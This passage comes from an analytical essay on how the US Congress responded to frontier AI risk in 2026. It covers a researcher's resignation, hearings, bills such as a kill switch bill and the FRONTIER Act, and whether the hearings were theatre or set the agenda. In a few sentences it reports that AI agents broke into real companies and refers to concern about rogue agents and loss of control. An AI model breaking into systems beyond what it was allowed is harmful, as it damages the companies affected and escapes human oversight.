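Coxon's resignation on 8 September seems to have turned this interest into alarm. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Solender later reported that several bipartisan efforts had appeared or revived within a week. Republican Russell Fry and Democrat Suhas Subramanyam founded one of the new ones, a caucus on AI small businesses that also planned to work on federal rules. But the Lieu–Moran kill switch bill and the FRONTIER Act already existed,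 so the resignation mostly drew attention to proposals that members had already written.

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claimed that Coxon's posts had brought three senators together behind one bill, which "a decade of hearings, forums, and vetoed bills" had failed to do. If the three are Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, this overstates the posts' effect, since Thune was already working on a bill in July.

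Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI is a useful comparison. Senators wrote letters afterward but did not rush to legislate. One difference, which Nolan (2026) identified in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, is that key staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Another is that AI agents had just broken into real companies. The two causes probably strengthened each other, and nobody can say how Congress would have reacted to Coxon without the break-ins.

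Company statements had mixed effects. Congress knew about the break-ins largely because the companies disclosed them. Dario Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, too late to have started the alarm, but his call made the danger harder to dismiss as an outsider's fantasy. The voluntary accord of 29 September had the opposite effect. That day Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

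Public opinion changed too slowly to explain a sudden rise in one month. According to Pew figures cited by Hickok and Rotenberg, the share of adults under 35 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 40% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Among all adults in June 2026, only 9% were more excited than concerned. This public concern made it safer for members to criticise AI companies, but the figures are not evidence that voters were thinking about loss of control, since people also worried about jobs, privacy and children.

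The midterm elections gave members a reason to speak before November and may matter more afterwards. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters opposed building a new data centre in their community, and by Hickok and Rotenberg's count, voters favoured restrictions in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. These results are strong evidence of what voters think about data centres but only weak evidence of what they think about frontier AI, because concern about electricity bills is very different from concern about rogue agents. The election's clearest effect was to change who will chair the committees.

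### The case that the hearings were theatre

A critic could argue that members used hearings to win attention, acted on little of what they learned, and left the companies largely unchanged. There is evidence for each claim.

Members seem to gain from grandstanding. *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (Park, 2023) tested this with the House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. Members who grandstanded more than in the previous Congress tended to win a larger share of the vote, according to Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021). The AI hearings were mostly about problems, and *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024) found more grandstanding at hearings of that kind than at hearings about solutions or how a policy is working.

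These findings show that members have a motive to perform, but they don't show that a hearing achieved nothing. Hawley's posters of chatbot messages were effective on television, but they were also good evidence. A hearing that only describes a problem may still be a necessary first step, since few members will support a remedy for a problem they have not heard of.

The critic's best evidence is the lack of follow-through. Hawley held both of his hearings without waiting for companies' documents, and Tokuda's question about losing control has no published answer. A committee that mainly wanted to learn would have pursued the documents and the answer. Some of this work may have happened in private, but the public cannot credit a committee for work it has not disclosed.

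Critics also point out that Congress passed no law. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted Johnson to delay the September recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. As members of the minority, they could demand this without agreeing on a bill, which fits Park's theory. But most bills fail anyway, and the hearings could have persuaded many members without persuading Johnson.

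### The case that the hearings set the agenda

A defender of the hearings could reply that they made loss of control a respectable subject before the break-ins and gave members proposals to use when the crisis came. If so, the benefit might take years to appear. Kingdon used the term "softening up" for how advocates get people used to an idea through speeches, bills and hearings long before a law has any chance of passing.

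The subject had become more respectable by June 2025, but AI models had also improved a great deal since the insiders testified, and members could read about them in the news. There would be more reason to credit the hearings if the change had appeared mainly among members who attended them. None of the House members who raised the danger in June 2025 had been at the Senate's 2024 hearing.

Congress also had proposals ready. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their evaluation bill almost ten months before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The clearest case of a witness influencing their work predates all four hearings in the table. Sam Altman proposed licensing to their subcommittee in May 2023, and their framework later included it. Other people had suggested licensing too, so even this case doesn't prove that a witness influenced them. Their later bill left licensing out.

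The weakest argument in the defence is that members who held hearings led the response to the crisis. Members hold hearings on subjects they already care about, so they might have led the response anyway. Thune and Warner helped lead it without having run any of these hearings.

The agenda-setting argument can be tested in 2027. If hearings supply ideas for later legislation, the next Congress's bills should contain some of the more specific proposals from September 2026, such as outside evaluators working inside companies or public reports on how much computing power goes to automating research. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) indicates that the new majority intends to act. If its bills take their main ideas from elsewhere, the hearings probably did less than their defenders think.

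The theatre and agenda-setting arguments can both be right about the same hearing. A senator's angry speech may reveal nothing new about a problem but still persuade colleagues that it deserves their time. The two sides often disagree because one asks whether Congress held a company to account and the other asks whether Congress noticed the danger.

### Committees with opposing agendas

Congress also has more than one agenda on AI, so saying that a hearing set "the agenda" is imprecise. On 1 December 2026, a House Science subcommittee held a hearing on how AI is improving American lives and advancing discovery. The House Science Committee's *Innovation at Work* (2026) lists as witnesses the mathematician Terence Tao, a co-founder of the drug-design company Generate:Biomedicines, and the heads of Rhodium Scientific and A11yVets. None represented a frontier AI company or an AI safety group.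 Two days later, senators on the Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang about smuggled chips.

Jay Obernolte, who chaired the Science subcommittee, had also sponsored the testing centre bill and the FRONTIER Act, so he evidently saw no conflict between promoting AI and writing safety rules for it. His choice of subject still affected what members heard that day, and a member who attended only such hearings could reasonably conclude that AI's main problem was slow adoption.

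A count of hearings by subject would show which agenda got more time, but nobody seems to have published a reliable one. Ban and colleagues sorted hearings into 21 topics, which are too broad to separate loss of control from chip exports. Hearing titles don't help much either. A title search for AI hearings would find the Committee on House Administration's *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026), which was about how Congress's own researchers might use AI. Sorting by title might also put the June 2025 hearing under China and miss the questions about loss of control.

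A better measure would be a count of what members asked about, like the tally of the June 2025 hearing. A researcher could publish the categories in advance, have two people sort each member's questions separately, and report how often they agreed. Including hearings like Obernolte's would show whether attention to risk had grown or committees were just holding more hearings on every aspect of AI.
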